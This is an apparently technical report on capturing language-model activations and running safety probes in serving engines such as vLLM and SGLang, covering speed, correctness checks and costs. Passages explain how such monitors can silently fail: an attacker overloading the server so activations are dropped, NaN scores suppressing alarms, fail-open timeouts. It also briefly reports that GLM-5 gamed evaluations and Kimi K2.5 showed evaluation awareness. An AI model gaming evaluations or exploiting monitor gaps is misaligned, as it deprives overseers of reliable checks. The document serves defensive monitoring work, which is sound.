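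The developers timed the vLLM-Lens plugin on 1,000 replies from OPT-30B, a 2022 model, while saving the residual stream at one layer for every token. The plugin was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM backend and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without extraction.

Most of the advantage over Transformers and TransformerLens probably comes from vLLM itself, which generates text much faster. The developers note that they had optimised vLLM-Lens on the cluster used for the comparison, which may have favoured it. They ran the other libraries with default settings, changing only the batch size to fit in memory. The comparison with nnsight is also out of date, because an experimental version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU, though it was still 1.9 times slower on four.

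Speed and support for several machines matter most with the largest open models. In a second test, vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing conversations:

| Model | Parameters | H100 GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
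| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

A team that can get 16 H100s can try many probes in a day on a trillion-parameter model, since a run takes under five minutes. Results from small models don't always carry over to larger ones. For example, Read and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5 gamed evaluations and Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated, but they didn't find these behaviors in smaller models.

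vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream, and anything else requires editing its source code. It returns activations after the reply is complete, so it can't stop a reply partway through. It can still screen prompts. A team could first request a single token, score the activations of the last prompt token, and ask for the full reply only if the score is low. With prefix caching, the second request would reuse most of the work of the first.

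nnsight can reach more parts of the model. The nnsight release notes for version 0.5.13, from December 2025, announce a rebuilt vLLM backend that can split a model across GPUs. The speed test above used version 0.6.3, which is older than the current 0.8.4. In a comparison of tools from October 2026, Khatri lists nnsight as working inside vLLM but notes that stopping a single request because of a probe's score still takes a custom generation loop.

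### Extraction with SGLang

Goodfire chose SGLang to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model, because its engineers thought SGLang would need fewer edits. They wanted training data for a sparse autoencoder, so they could prepare all the texts in advance and run only prefill. This let them do without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decoding.

Goodfire's version of SGLang first copies each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast. A separate thread moves it to the CPU while the model continues with the next batch. Another thread then works out which document each row came from, compresses the data and writes it to disk. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, ten machines need about six hours to process three billion tokens. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken close to a week on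 the same hardware. One layer of activations for those three billion tokens takes up about 33 TB.

Users can attach PyTorch hooks to SGLang through its startup settings, without modifying its code. SGLang's *Model Hooks* describes how to list module names, each with a Python function that creates the hook. The hooks stay attached until the server stops and receive the whole batch, so users have to write code to match rows to requests. The hooks probably also miss decoding steps unless the operator turns off CUDA graphs.

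A misspelled module name could leave this kind of monitor switched off, because SGLang logs a warning and starts anyway when no module matches the name. An operator who relies on such a hook for safety should therefore send a test request after every start and check that a score comes back.

### Capturing activations without giving up CUDA graphs

DMI-Lib, by Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland, captures activations with a GPU operation instead of a Python hook, so the engine records the capture in the CUDA graph and repeats it at every step. The operation copies activations to a ring buffer, a fixed area of GPU memory that the software reuses once it has read the old contents. A CPU thread empties the buffer in the background, matches each activation with its request and sends the result to a database.

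In tests with Hugging Face Transformers on an H100, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time when capturing seven points in every layer. The tests used 500 conversations and three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary PyTorch hooks at the same points added 34% to 60%, and nnsight added 54% to 71%. In live serving with vLLM 0.17, DMI-Lib captured the hidden states of every layer with an average overhead of about 6%. At up to 16 requests per second, it added less than 10% to the time per generated token.

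The buffer takes up a little GPU memory. With a 2 GB buffer, the server could handle 116 requests to Qwen3-14B at once instead of 124.

Overhead stays this low only while the link to the CPU can keep up. In a prefill-only test on a small model, capturing activations at 325 points, including the full attention weights, made processing take roughly seven to eight times as long as without capture. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. By default, DMI-Lib handles an overload by capturing everything and letting the model slow down. It can also skip some requests, either the newest ones or those that don't match a rule set by the operator, which cut the overhead in one test from 692% to 56%. Capturing less is usually the better solution, and a monitor with a few probes rarely needs more than one or two layers.

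DMI-Lib's developers also report on the DMI project page that, on prompts for Qwen3-4B, it captured 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's built-in extraction, with 15 to 17 times less overhead. DMI's *Beyond Hidden States* explains that most of the extra data comes from parts of the model that the built-in feature doesn't save, such as queries, keys, values and MLP inputs. A team that only needs the residual stream gains little from this data but could still benefit from the lower overhead.

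DMI-Lib is a research preview for the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families. It can't change activations, and a streaming interface for live monitoring is still only planned, so for now it is better for recording live traffic than for reacting to it.

IBM's vLLM Hook also captures activations inside CUDA graphs, but only since version 1. The earlier version was slow when it had a lot to copy. In tests by Yu and colleagues at one request per second, it had to copy every layer and waited for each copy to finish. It took 152 to 252 milliseconds to produce the first token, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM. IBM's own tests, which read much less, showed a smaller slowdown. Ko and Chen (2026) report in *vLLM.hook* that detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input) raised the running time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, while asking the language model itself to check the input raised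 it to 1.153 seconds.

Version 1 of vLLM Hook came out in November 2026. It runs on Model Runner V2 and works with the usual `vllm serve` command. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining decoding overhead as small. The slow results above are for the old version, so a team considering version 1 would need to measure it on its own workload.

vLLM Hook separates capture from analysis. A worker runs inside vLLM and copies hidden states, copies queries and keys, or applies a steering vector. An analyzer then computes a result from the copies. The prompt-injection detector, for example, uses queries and keys to recalculate the attention weights of a few heads, which the fast attention code never stores. It then measures how much attention goes to the original instructions, and a low value suggests an attack. Another example scores the last prompt token before an AI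 agent takes its next step, to estimate whether that step will follow instructions planted in a tool's output.

According to an August 2026 copy of IBM's *vLLM.hook* page, capturing only the last token's activations takes about the same time for short and long prompts. That makes vLLM Hook a good choice for probes that score a whole request from one vector. It can also steer live replies, but operators have to write their own code to stop a request when the score is high.

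### What should happen when a probe raises an alarm or fails?

Undercurrent, which Khatri released in November 2026, includes the tools needed to act on a probe's score. The operator specifies the layers, tokens and probe in a short configuration file and decides how the server should respond to the score.

An inline probe runs as part of generation, and the server waits for its result before continuing. The server can then stop a reply before the user gets any more of it, but the time the probe takes delays the reply. An asynchronous probe runs in a separate thread and gets copies of the activations through a queue. It shouldn't slow the reply much, but the user may already have read the text by the time the probe flags it.

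The alarm can abort the request or only flag it for later review. Aborting makes sense when even a few more words could do serious harm and false alarms are rare. Flagging is better for a new probe, because the operator can measure its false-positive rate on real traffic before it affects any users. Operators can also combine the two, for example with an inline probe on the last prompt token and an asynchronous probe that monitors the reply.

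vLLM doesn't stop an aborted request immediately. The engine plans a whole step for all requests before it checks for cancelled ones, so an aborted request usually produces at least one more token, and sometimes a few under heavy load. If the server waits for a slow probe, every other request in the batch waits too.

The operator also needs to decide what happens when a probe crashes or takes too long. A monitor that fails open lets the reply continue unchecked, which keeps the service running. If the monitor fails closed, it stops the reply, so a broken probe can take down the whole service. In Undercurrent, the operator sets a time limit for an inline probe and chooses whether it fails open or closed when it exceeds that limit.

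After five failures in a row, Undercurrent logs a warning and switches the probe to a simpler mode. According to Khatri, the server then waits until the probe finishes, however long that takes. A probe that hangs could therefore block generation, and the choice to fail closed on a timeout would no longer apply. This case is worth testing before relying on Undercurrent as a safety control.

The main risk with an asynchronous probe is that activations arrive faster than the probe can process them. When the queue is full, Undercurrent can drop the oldest activation, drop the newest one, or slow down generation. Khatri tested all three options with GPT-2 on a laptop. The model took about 47 milliseconds per token, and the probe had an artificial delay of 100 milliseconds per activation. The queue could hold four activations.

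| Setting | Time to last token | Activations processed | Activations dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 2.96 s | – | – |
| Drop the oldest | 2.67 s | 479 | 529 |
| Drop the newest | 2.69 s | 503 | 505 |
| Slow down generation | 5.96 s | 1,008 | 0 |

Dropping activations kept replies fast, but the probe missed about half of the tokens. These runs were slightly faster than the run without a probe, presumably because of random variation. Slowing down generation preserved every activation but doubled the generation time. Missing half the tokens may not matter much for a probe that averages over a long reply. A probe that looks for a few harmful tokens could easily miss them, and an attacker might overload the server to cause such gaps. Undercurrent counts the dropped activations, so an operator could treat a reply with many gaps as unchecked.

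Fast probes add little delay in the same setup. A small neural network took about 0.16 milliseconds per activation, so running eight inline added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7%. Generation speed varied too much between runs for Khatri to measure any slowdown directly.

Khatri has not yet measured the overhead on a GPU, where it could be much higher. Yu and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, so an overhead of 1.28 milliseconds would add 18%. A busy server would also have to run the probes for every request in the batch. With 32 requests and one such probe each, running them one after another would take about 5 milliseconds per step. A linear probe that scored the whole batch on the GPU would avoid nearly all of this overhead. Undercurrent 0.1.0 copies each activation to the CPU first, but GPU probes are planned.

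The vLLM part of Undercurrent is experimental. It requires vLLM 0.28, runs without CUDA graphs and has passed its tests only on a single GPU worker. The plain `vllm serve` command doesn't start the monitoring, so operators have to use Undercurrent's example server or build one. By October 22, 2026, NVIDIA's serving software Dynamo included vLLM 0.31, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, so teams that use Undercurrent have to stay on an older version of vLLM.

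### Choosing a tool

vLLM's built-in extraction is the simplest option for collecting a training set, but vLLM-Lens is better for very large models or when some requests also need steering. For live traffic, vLLM Hook is a good first choice because it supports the new model runner and keeps CUDA graphs. Undercurrent is the only tool here with a ready-made way to stop a reply when a probe's score is high, but it suits a pilot better than a busy service.

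| Tool and version | Offline extraction | Live observation | Live intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's built-in extraction (since 0.18) | Good for hidden states | Only through saved files | No |
| vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 | Good, including trillion-parameter models | After each reply | Steering set in the request |
| nnsight 0.8.4 with vLLM | Good for custom experiments | Possible with custom code | Edits to activations; stopping needs custom code |
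| SGLang hooks | Possible, but the user must map rows to requests | Possible with custom code | Possible with custom code |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Good for a few layers or heads | Good | Steering; stopping needs custom code |
| DMI-Lib (research preview) | Good for large amounts of data | Good for recording | No |
| Undercurrent 0.1.0 | Possible, mainly for small jobs | Yes, but experimental in vLLM | Can stop a reply; no steering |

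## How can a team check that a tool reads the right numbers?

A linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, one for each number in the activation it reads. Many of the model's activations have that length, including the embeddings, the residual stream after each of the 32 layers, and the output of every attention and MLP block. If a tool passes the probe the wrong activation, the probe still returns an ordinary-looking score instead of an error.

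A probe can easily read the wrong numbers when a team trains it with a research library and then runs it in a serving engine. Schmitt-Ulms warns of "a whole class of potential bugs" from minor mismatches between the hidden states of Transformers and vLLM. A team can avoid many of these bugs by collecting the training activations in the engine that will run the probe.

### Layer numbers and the last layer

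Tsatsos (2026) writes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that, for Llama and Qwen2, the first entry in `hidden_states` is the embedding and the last has already gone through the final rescaling step. GPT-2 uses the same order.

Other tools number the same vectors differently. PyTorch modules count from zero, while the layer IDs in vLLM's Llama code give the number of layers that have already run. The residual stream after 20 layers therefore has several names:

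| Tool | Name of the vector |
|---|---|
| PyTorch hook on the Hugging Face model | output of `model.model.layers[19]` |
| Transformers option | `hidden_states[20]` |
| TransformerLens | `blocks.19.hook_out` or `blocks.20.hook_in` |
| vLLM's built-in extraction | layer ID 20 |

A team that trains a probe on `hidden_states[20]` and then hooks `layers[20]` reads the next layer by mistake. Neighbouring layers usually hold similar vectors, so the probe may lose only a little accuracy, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

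The last layer has an additional problem. According to vLLM's documentation, a user can extract the last layer's output by passing the number of layers as the ID, but vLLM doesn't apply the final rescaling to it. Hugging Face does. Take the toy activation (3, 4) from the logit-lens example, which becomes (0.85, 1.13) after rescaling, and a probe with weights (1, 1) and a constant of −3:

```
trained on the rescaled vector:  0.85 + 1.13 − 3 = −1.02   no alarm
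fed the raw vector:              3 + 4 − 3       =  4      alarm
```

The team can fix this by applying the model's final rescaling step to the vLLM vector, or avoid it by choosing an earlier layer. The problem rarely affected Tsatsos' experiments, because the method chose a layer separately for each of eight test groups in four model families and picked the last layer only once.

### Weights that a library has changed

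The old TransformerLens loader changed the weights in ways that left the model's predictions the same but altered some activations. TransformerLens' migration guide lists three changes that it made by default:

- `fold_ln` merges the learned scale of a normalisation step into the matrix that follows. The product of the two stays the same, but a hook between them returns different numbers.
- `center_writing_weights` shifts the weights that write to the residual stream so that the numbers in each residual vector average zero.
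- `center_unembed` shifts all next-token scores at a position by the same amount, which cancels out in the softmax.

Centring doesn't change GPT-2's output, because the model's normalisation steps subtract the average anyway. But a probe reads the residual stream before that subtraction, so centring can change its score. For example, the vector (3, 4, 8) has an average of 5 and becomes (−2, −1, 3) when centred. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) gives the original vector a score of 7 and the centred one a score of −3.

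The new loader skips these changes, so an old probe may need `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which restores them. This option isn't available in vLLM, so a team moving an old GPT-2 probe there would have to centre the activations itself or retrain the probe.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to these adjustments. Each of their layers has many MLP blocks (the experts), and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Rewriting the weights changes the rounding slightly, which can make the router select a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on Mixtral in half precision, in which the error in the next-token scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision.

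### The MLP output in place of the residual stream

A Hugging Face Llama layer returns the residual stream. In vLLM, the same layer returns two tensors. `hidden_states` is only the MLP block's output, and `residual` is the stream before that output is added. vLLM adds the two at the start of the next layer, in the same GPU operation as the normalisation.

Some research code still unpacks a layer's output with `output[0]`, like the old nnsight scripts for GPT-2. In vLLM, the same expression returns the MLP output. If the stream before the addition is (5, 1) and the MLP output is (0.2, −0.3), the probe should get (5.2, 0.7) but gets (0.2, −0.3). The correct hook adds the two:

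```python
def read_stream(module, inputs, output):
    mlp_output, residual = output
    saved.append((mlp_output + residual).detach())
```

Adding the two tensors also avoids a second mistake, because the sum is a new tensor. Khatri points out that vLLM later overwrites both original tensors, so a hook that stores only a reference to them could end up with numbers from a later step. The Undercurrent library adds the two tensors, accepts a single tensor from models such as GPT-2, and stops with an error if a layer returns anything else.

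### Templates and padding

A tool can read the right tensor at the wrong token. A chat template adds formatting tokens around a user's message, so the last token of the prompt is usually not the last token of the message. Fomin found that the choice between those two tokens can change a probe's accuracy by tens of percentage points.

Averaging over several tokens doesn't avoid the problem. Tsatsos trained probes on text without a chat template and averaged the activations of the last eight tokens. If a template added five tokens after the message, five of the eight tokens averaged would be formatting that was absent from the probes' training data.

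Padding causes a similar error when research code processes several texts at once. The software adds meaningless tokens to the shorter texts so that all have the same length. If it adds them on the right, `activations[:, -1]` selects a padding token for every text except the longest. Tsatsos padded on the left, which keeps the real last token at the end. A serving engine with continuous batching normally needs no padding, so a probe trained on padding tokens by mistake would receive quite different inputs in use.

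A quick check is to print the text of the token at the chosen position for a few prompts of different lengths. vLLM's built-in extraction saves the token IDs, which makes this easy.

### Can capturing activations change the reply?

A hook that only copies an activation can still change the model's output slightly. Models usually run in bfloat16, a two-byte format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A compiler can merge several operations into one and keep the intermediate results in float32, a more precise four-byte format. If a hook copies one of those intermediate results, the GPU has to write it to memory in bfloat16, so 1.003 becomes 1. The next operation continues from the rounded number.

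Yu and colleagues tested this for DMI-Lib by comparing the output of Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM with and without each hook. "Identical" means that every bit of the output was the same:

| Captured activation | Output in bfloat16 | Output in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | identical | identical |
| Residual stream, before and after normalisation | identical | identical |
| Queries and keys | slightly different | identical |
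| Values, head outputs and attention output | identical | identical |
| Attention scores and weights | not accessible | not accessible |
| MLP input, neurons and output | identical | identical |
| Final normalised vector and next-token scores | identical | identical |

This is reassuring for most probes, which read the residual stream. But the test covered only one small model in one engine, and another compiler may merge different operations. A team can repeat the test by generating replies to the same prompts with the hook on and off.

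### Rounding errors from batch size and precision

Activations also vary between runs even when there is no bug, because the order of additions affects rounding. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPU programs often split long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations on a busy server than on a quiet one.

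*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much this affects probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri ran the models with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in float32, bfloat16 and float16 (another two-byte format), and saved activations at four depths for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. They were logistic regressions and neural networks with one or three hidden layers.

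This gave 768 usable probes, all trained on activations from runs with a batch size of 4. Khatri then tested each probe on activations from the other batch sizes and formats. Retraining the probes on the same stored activations reproduced every accuracy figure exactly, so any differences in accuracy came from the activations.

In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the activations at the last prompt token by about 1% of their length for the two larger models and 0.5% for Gemma. For Gemma, that was slightly more than the effect of switching from float32 to bfloat16. The shift was about eight times smaller in float16, as expected from its three extra bits of precision. In float32, the prompt activations of Llama and Qwen were almost always bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes.

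These shifts hardly affected probes that read the prompt, whose accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. In a more detailed test, Khatri ran final-layer probes on the same examples from two runs and counted the verdicts that changed. For probes that read the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed.

During generation, rounding can change the text itself. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the model continues from a different token. A change of batch size in bfloat16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of examples, and by the 20th token the two runs were on different tokens for 25%. The table separates examples where the recorded tokens matched from examples where they differed at one or more of the recorded positions:

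| Token that the probe read | Changed verdicts, all examples | Same tokens | Different tokens | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

Most verdict changes during generation therefore came from changes in the text. In float32, varying only the batch size changed no tokens at the recorded positions and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

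The labels in this study describe the input, so if two runs give different verdicts on the same review, one must be wrong. When a probe judges the reply instead, both verdicts may be correct because the replies differ. This still makes audits harder, since repeating a flagged request may not reproduce the reply that was flagged.

### Why accuracy hides changed verdicts

Accuracy measures how many verdicts are right, so it can stay the same when individual verdicts change. Suppose a probe gets 900 of 1,000 examples right. If 14 of those become wrong in a second run and 14 others become right, accuracy is still 90%, even though 28 verdicts have changed.

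Khatri's results followed this pattern at the 20th generated token, where 6,671 verdicts changed from negative to positive and 6,813 changed the other way. The share of changed verdicts was about nine times the average change in accuracy. AUROC also barely changed, because most of the examples whose verdicts changed were already close to the threshold.

The low rate at the prompt may be too optimistic for a safety monitor. Film reviews and spam are fairly easy to classify, so few examples are close to the threshold. Changes could be more common for a monitor with a strict false-positive limit on harder data. Khatri also used much smaller batches than a busy server would, and didn't test continuous batching or models split across several GPUs.

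### When the numbers overflow

Khatri had to discard all the float16 runs of Gemma-3-4B because some of the model's residual activations exceed 65,504, the largest number that float16 can store. Every saved activation from the middle of the network onwards and every next-token score became NaN ("not a number"). The early-layer activations were still finite, but those from generated tokens were also useless because the model had chosen the tokens from invalid scores.

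This failure could silently turn off a monitor's alarm. In Python, `score >= threshold` is false whenever the score is NaN, so the alarm never goes off. The code should check that each score is finite and treat an invalid one as a failed probe. bfloat16 avoids this overflow because it has about the same range as float32.

### A short test procedure

The first test is to run the tool and the original Hugging Face model on the same token IDs in float32 and compare their next-token log probabilities. These are better to compare than raw scores because harmless shifts, like the one from `center_unembed`, cancel out. A large difference means that the tool is running the model incorrectly or has loaded different weights. A match doesn't show that the hook is in the right place, since a misplaced hook leaves the scores unchanged.

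To check the hook, the team can capture the same activation in two backends and calculate the relative error for each token:

```python
def relative_error(reference, captured):
    a, b = reference.float(), captured.float()
    return ((a - b).norm() / a.norm()).item()
```

Undercurrent's own test does this for Transformers and vLLM by comparing the first and last layers token by token, in float32, and allows an error of at most 0.001. It uses a tiny Llama and a tiny GPT-2 with random weights, which are enough to test both kinds of layer output. Capturing the MLP output by mistake would give an error of around 1. The same limit would be too strict in bfloat16, where rounding alone can cause an error of 0.01. The test should also run several prompts of different lengths at once, to catch mistakes in matching rows to requests.

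The team should then save a description of the activation with the probe. Undercurrent's training example stores the layer, tensor and position, and uses them to configure the live probe. It makes sense to add the template and anything else that could change the numbers:

```json
{
  "model": "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct",
  "tensor": "residual stream, not normalised",
  "layers_completed": 20,
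  "position": "last prompt token, after the template",
  "chat_template": "model default, ready for a reply",
  "weight_processing": "none",
  "precision": "bfloat16",
  "transformers_version": "5.19.0"
}
```

Saving one test prompt with its token IDs, activation and score is also useful, because the server can repeat it after every software update.

The last test is to score the same examples in the training setup and in the serving engine, at the threshold the monitor will use, and count the changed verdicts in each direction:

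```python
import numpy as np

assert np.isfinite(reference).all() and np.isfinite(serving).all()
before = reference >= threshold
after = serving >= threshold
print("new alarms:", (~before & after).sum())
print("lost alarms:", (before & ~after).sum())
```

For a probe on the prompt, about eight verdicts in 10,000 would change at Khatri's rate. If 200 change, the cause is more likely to be a wrong layer, template or tensor than rounding. For a probe on the reply, the team can save the generated text and run the same tokens through both setups, which separates errors in the tool from changes in the text. The team can then let each setup generate its own replies to see how often verdicts will vary in use. If they vary too much, Khatri suggests using GPU code whose results don't depend on the batch size, or processing the finished reply again under fixed settings before scoring it. The second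 option comes too late to stop a reply that the user is already reading.

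## What can a small team build, and what does it cost?

One to five people can train a working probe in days and a fairly good one in weeks. Graphics processors are rarely the main expense. A probe for an 8-billion-parameter model takes less than $100 of rented computing, but labeling its training data can easily cost more than twenty times as much.

### On a laptop

The toxicity probe that comes with Undercurrent, the library for running probes on live traffic, is about the smallest complete project. Khatri took 2,000 online comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset with toxicity ratings from crowd workers. Half were toxic, meaning they had a crowd score of at least 0.5. Khatri ran the comments through GPT-2, saved the residual stream at the last token, and trained a logistic probe at each of five layers on 1,400 comments, keeping 300 for validation and 300 for testing. Each run took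 about four minutes on a laptop processor, almost all of it spent collecting activations.

The test AUROC was 0.82 at the earliest layer and about 0.85 at the highest-scoring one. From layer 3 onwards, the layers' scores differed by less than the sampling error of a 300-comment test set (about 0.02), so the experiment can't show which layer is best.

Khatri then attached the layer-6 probe to the running model with a threshold of 0.5. A friendly comment about a recipe scored 0.025, and the model replied as usual. An insult scored 0.991, and the software stopped the reply after one token.

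These two examples make the probe look better than it is. Its test accuracy at that layer was 77.7%, so it misclassified about 67 of the 300 test comments. Khatri writes that it "is not a toxicity detector", because GPT-2 is small, the raters have biases, and nobody has tested how the probe performs on unusual or hostile input. Still, the exercise shows that one person can train a probe on labelled text and use it to stop a model's reply, all in an afternoon.

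A laptop is also useful for testing whether an idea deserves a bigger experiment. The post *Try training token-level probes* describes a probe that highlights the tokens that make a statement false. It took one person about a day, with roughly 100 examples and Qwen2 0.5B, and worked surprisingly well on that toy dataset.

### On one rented GPU

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built a much more serious version of the same idea in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). Their probes mark hallucinations, which are false details presented as fact, while the model is still writing. They focused on entities such as names, dates, quantities and citations because a checker can look up each one.

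The researchers collected more than 20,000 prompts that ask for long, detailed answers about medicine, law, famous people and research papers. Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered samples of these prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web, and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

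A label covers a whole entity, but the error may be in only one token. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

```
loss = (1 − ω) · (sum of the errors on all tokens, with entity tokens counted ten times)
     +      ω  · (sum of the errors on the highest-scoring token of each entity)
```

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first the probe learns from every token, and later it is trained to flag at least one token in each hallucinated entity and none in the supported ones.

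The simpler probe is linear and reads one layer near the end of the model. The other adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices, to the earlier layers to make the activations easier for the probe to read. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison method in each row is the best of three that measure uncertainty in the model's output.

| Test data | Best uncertainty method | Linear probe | LoRA probe | TPR of LoRA probe at 10% FPR |
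|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 68% |
| Medical answers, not used in training | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 68% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 91% |
| Mathematics, not used in training | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 69% |

The probes work much better than the uncertainty methods on long answers. On trivia and mathematics, the linear probe for this model was slightly worse than the best uncertainty method, so a team working on short answers should first try the uncertainty methods, which need no labels.

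A 10% false-positive rate is also high for text that contains many facts. In an answer with 40 correct details, the probe would wrongly flag about four, and it would still miss nearly a third of the hallucinated details. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production.

Some of the missed cases may be labelling errors. To check the labels, the researchers planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If 300 of 1,000 entities were false, Claude would, at those rates, correctly flag 242 of them and wrongly flag 111 of the 700 true ones. About 31% of the "hallucinated" labels would then be wrong, and a perfect probe would seem to catch only about 69% of hallucinations, close to the 68% in the table. Claude's error rates may be different on real answers, but improving the labels could help as much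 as improving the probe.

Another disadvantage of LoRA adapters is that, unlike linear probes, they change the model. Without a safeguard, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B won only 35.9% of comparisons with the original model, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty for changes in the next-token probabilities fixed this almost completely. The model then won 52.8% of comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.890.

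The team also tried stopping a reply whenever the probe scored a token above 0.5 and answering "I don't know" instead. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of a set of hard factual questions and got 27.9% of those right. With it, the model attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but right answers also fell from about 21 to 10. That tradeoff might suit a legal database but not a general assistant.

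The code and labelled data are public, and other groups work on the same problem. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses separate probes to find where an entity begins and ends, judge whether it is hallucinated, and grade the model's attempts to correct it.

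### On a model too large to own

A single researcher can study a model with hundreds of billions of parameters by renting a machine for a few hours. For example, the post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* repeats an experiment by Lindsey at Anthropic, who added the direction for a concept to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an "injected thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. The replication used vLLM-Lens to run the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B, which succeeded in none of 400 trials. Llama also never reported an injected thought in 80 trials without an injection.

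The 400 trials covered two concepts, five strengths and two ways of asking, with 20 trials for each combination. If Llama had succeeded 20% of the time at any one of these combinations, the chance of no successes in its 20 trials would have been about 1%. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence about the settings tested, but it doesn't explain why Claude behaves differently. The researcher suspects Anthropic's later training, but testing that directly would require access to Claude's activations.

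To fit the model on eight H100s with 80 GB each, the researcher had to store the weights at one byte per parameter instead of the usual two. The post lists this rounding as one reason the result might be wrong. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed an H100 SXM at $4.39 an hour in November 2026 and an H200, which has 141 GB of memory, at $5.29. Eight H100s therefore cost about $35 an hour and eight H200s about $42. Eight H200s have enough memory for the weights at two bytes per parameter, so someone could test whether the rounding affected the result for about $7 more an hour.

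*Plans Fade Fast* (2026), a study of language-model agents, was a larger project. Its experiments on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters took about 98 H200-hours, or $518 at Runpod's price. Training the probes and analysing the results took two days on an ordinary processor. The $518 covers only the experiments kept in the paper, and a team should expect to pay for some failed ones too.

Shared servers can reduce the bill to zero. NDIF lists Llama-3.1-405B among its hosted models, and *eDIF* (Mayer, Lanquillon and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of an NDIF-compatible European cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany.

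A bigger model doesn't necessarily give a much better probe. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) trained probes on four Llama models to tell true claims from false ones. The AUROC was 0.726 with 3 billion parameters, 0.736 with 8 billion, 0.745 with 70 billion and 0.758 with 405 billion. The probe on the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.767 when that model read claims written by the largest one. For this task, a team could do nearly all of its work on the small model and rent the large one only for a final check.

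### A budget for an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a team wants a linear probe that marks hallucinated details in the answers of Llama-3.1-8B. The budget below rests on these assumptions:

- **Examples:** 3,000 answers, with 2,000 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. At 1,500 tokens each, that makes 4.5 million tokens.
- **GPU time:** one H100 SXM. Generating the answers takes 75 minutes at 1,000 tokens per second, a cautious speed for a model of this size. Reading them again to save activations takes about eight minutes at 10,000 tokens per second. Setup, mistakes and repeats usually take much longer than the final run, so the budget allows 20 hours.
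- **Storage:** four candidate layers at every token, at two bytes per number, plus 16 GB for the model's weights, for one month.
- **Labels:** $0.70 per answer, which Obeso and colleagues paid in 2025 for Claude 4 Sonnet with web search.
- **Human check:** 200 labels at five minutes each, by someone who earns $40 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 20 hours × $4.39 | $88 |
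| Storage | (4.5 million × 4,096 × 2 bytes × 4 layers + 16 GB) × $0.07 per GB | $11 |
| Labels | 3,000 × $0.70 | $2,100 |
| Human check | 200 × 5 minutes × $40 per hour | $667 |
| Total | | $2,866 |

Labelling and checking make up 97% of the total. The total excludes wages for the rest of the work. Two people working full time for four weeks at the same hourly rate would add $12,800, more than four times that total.

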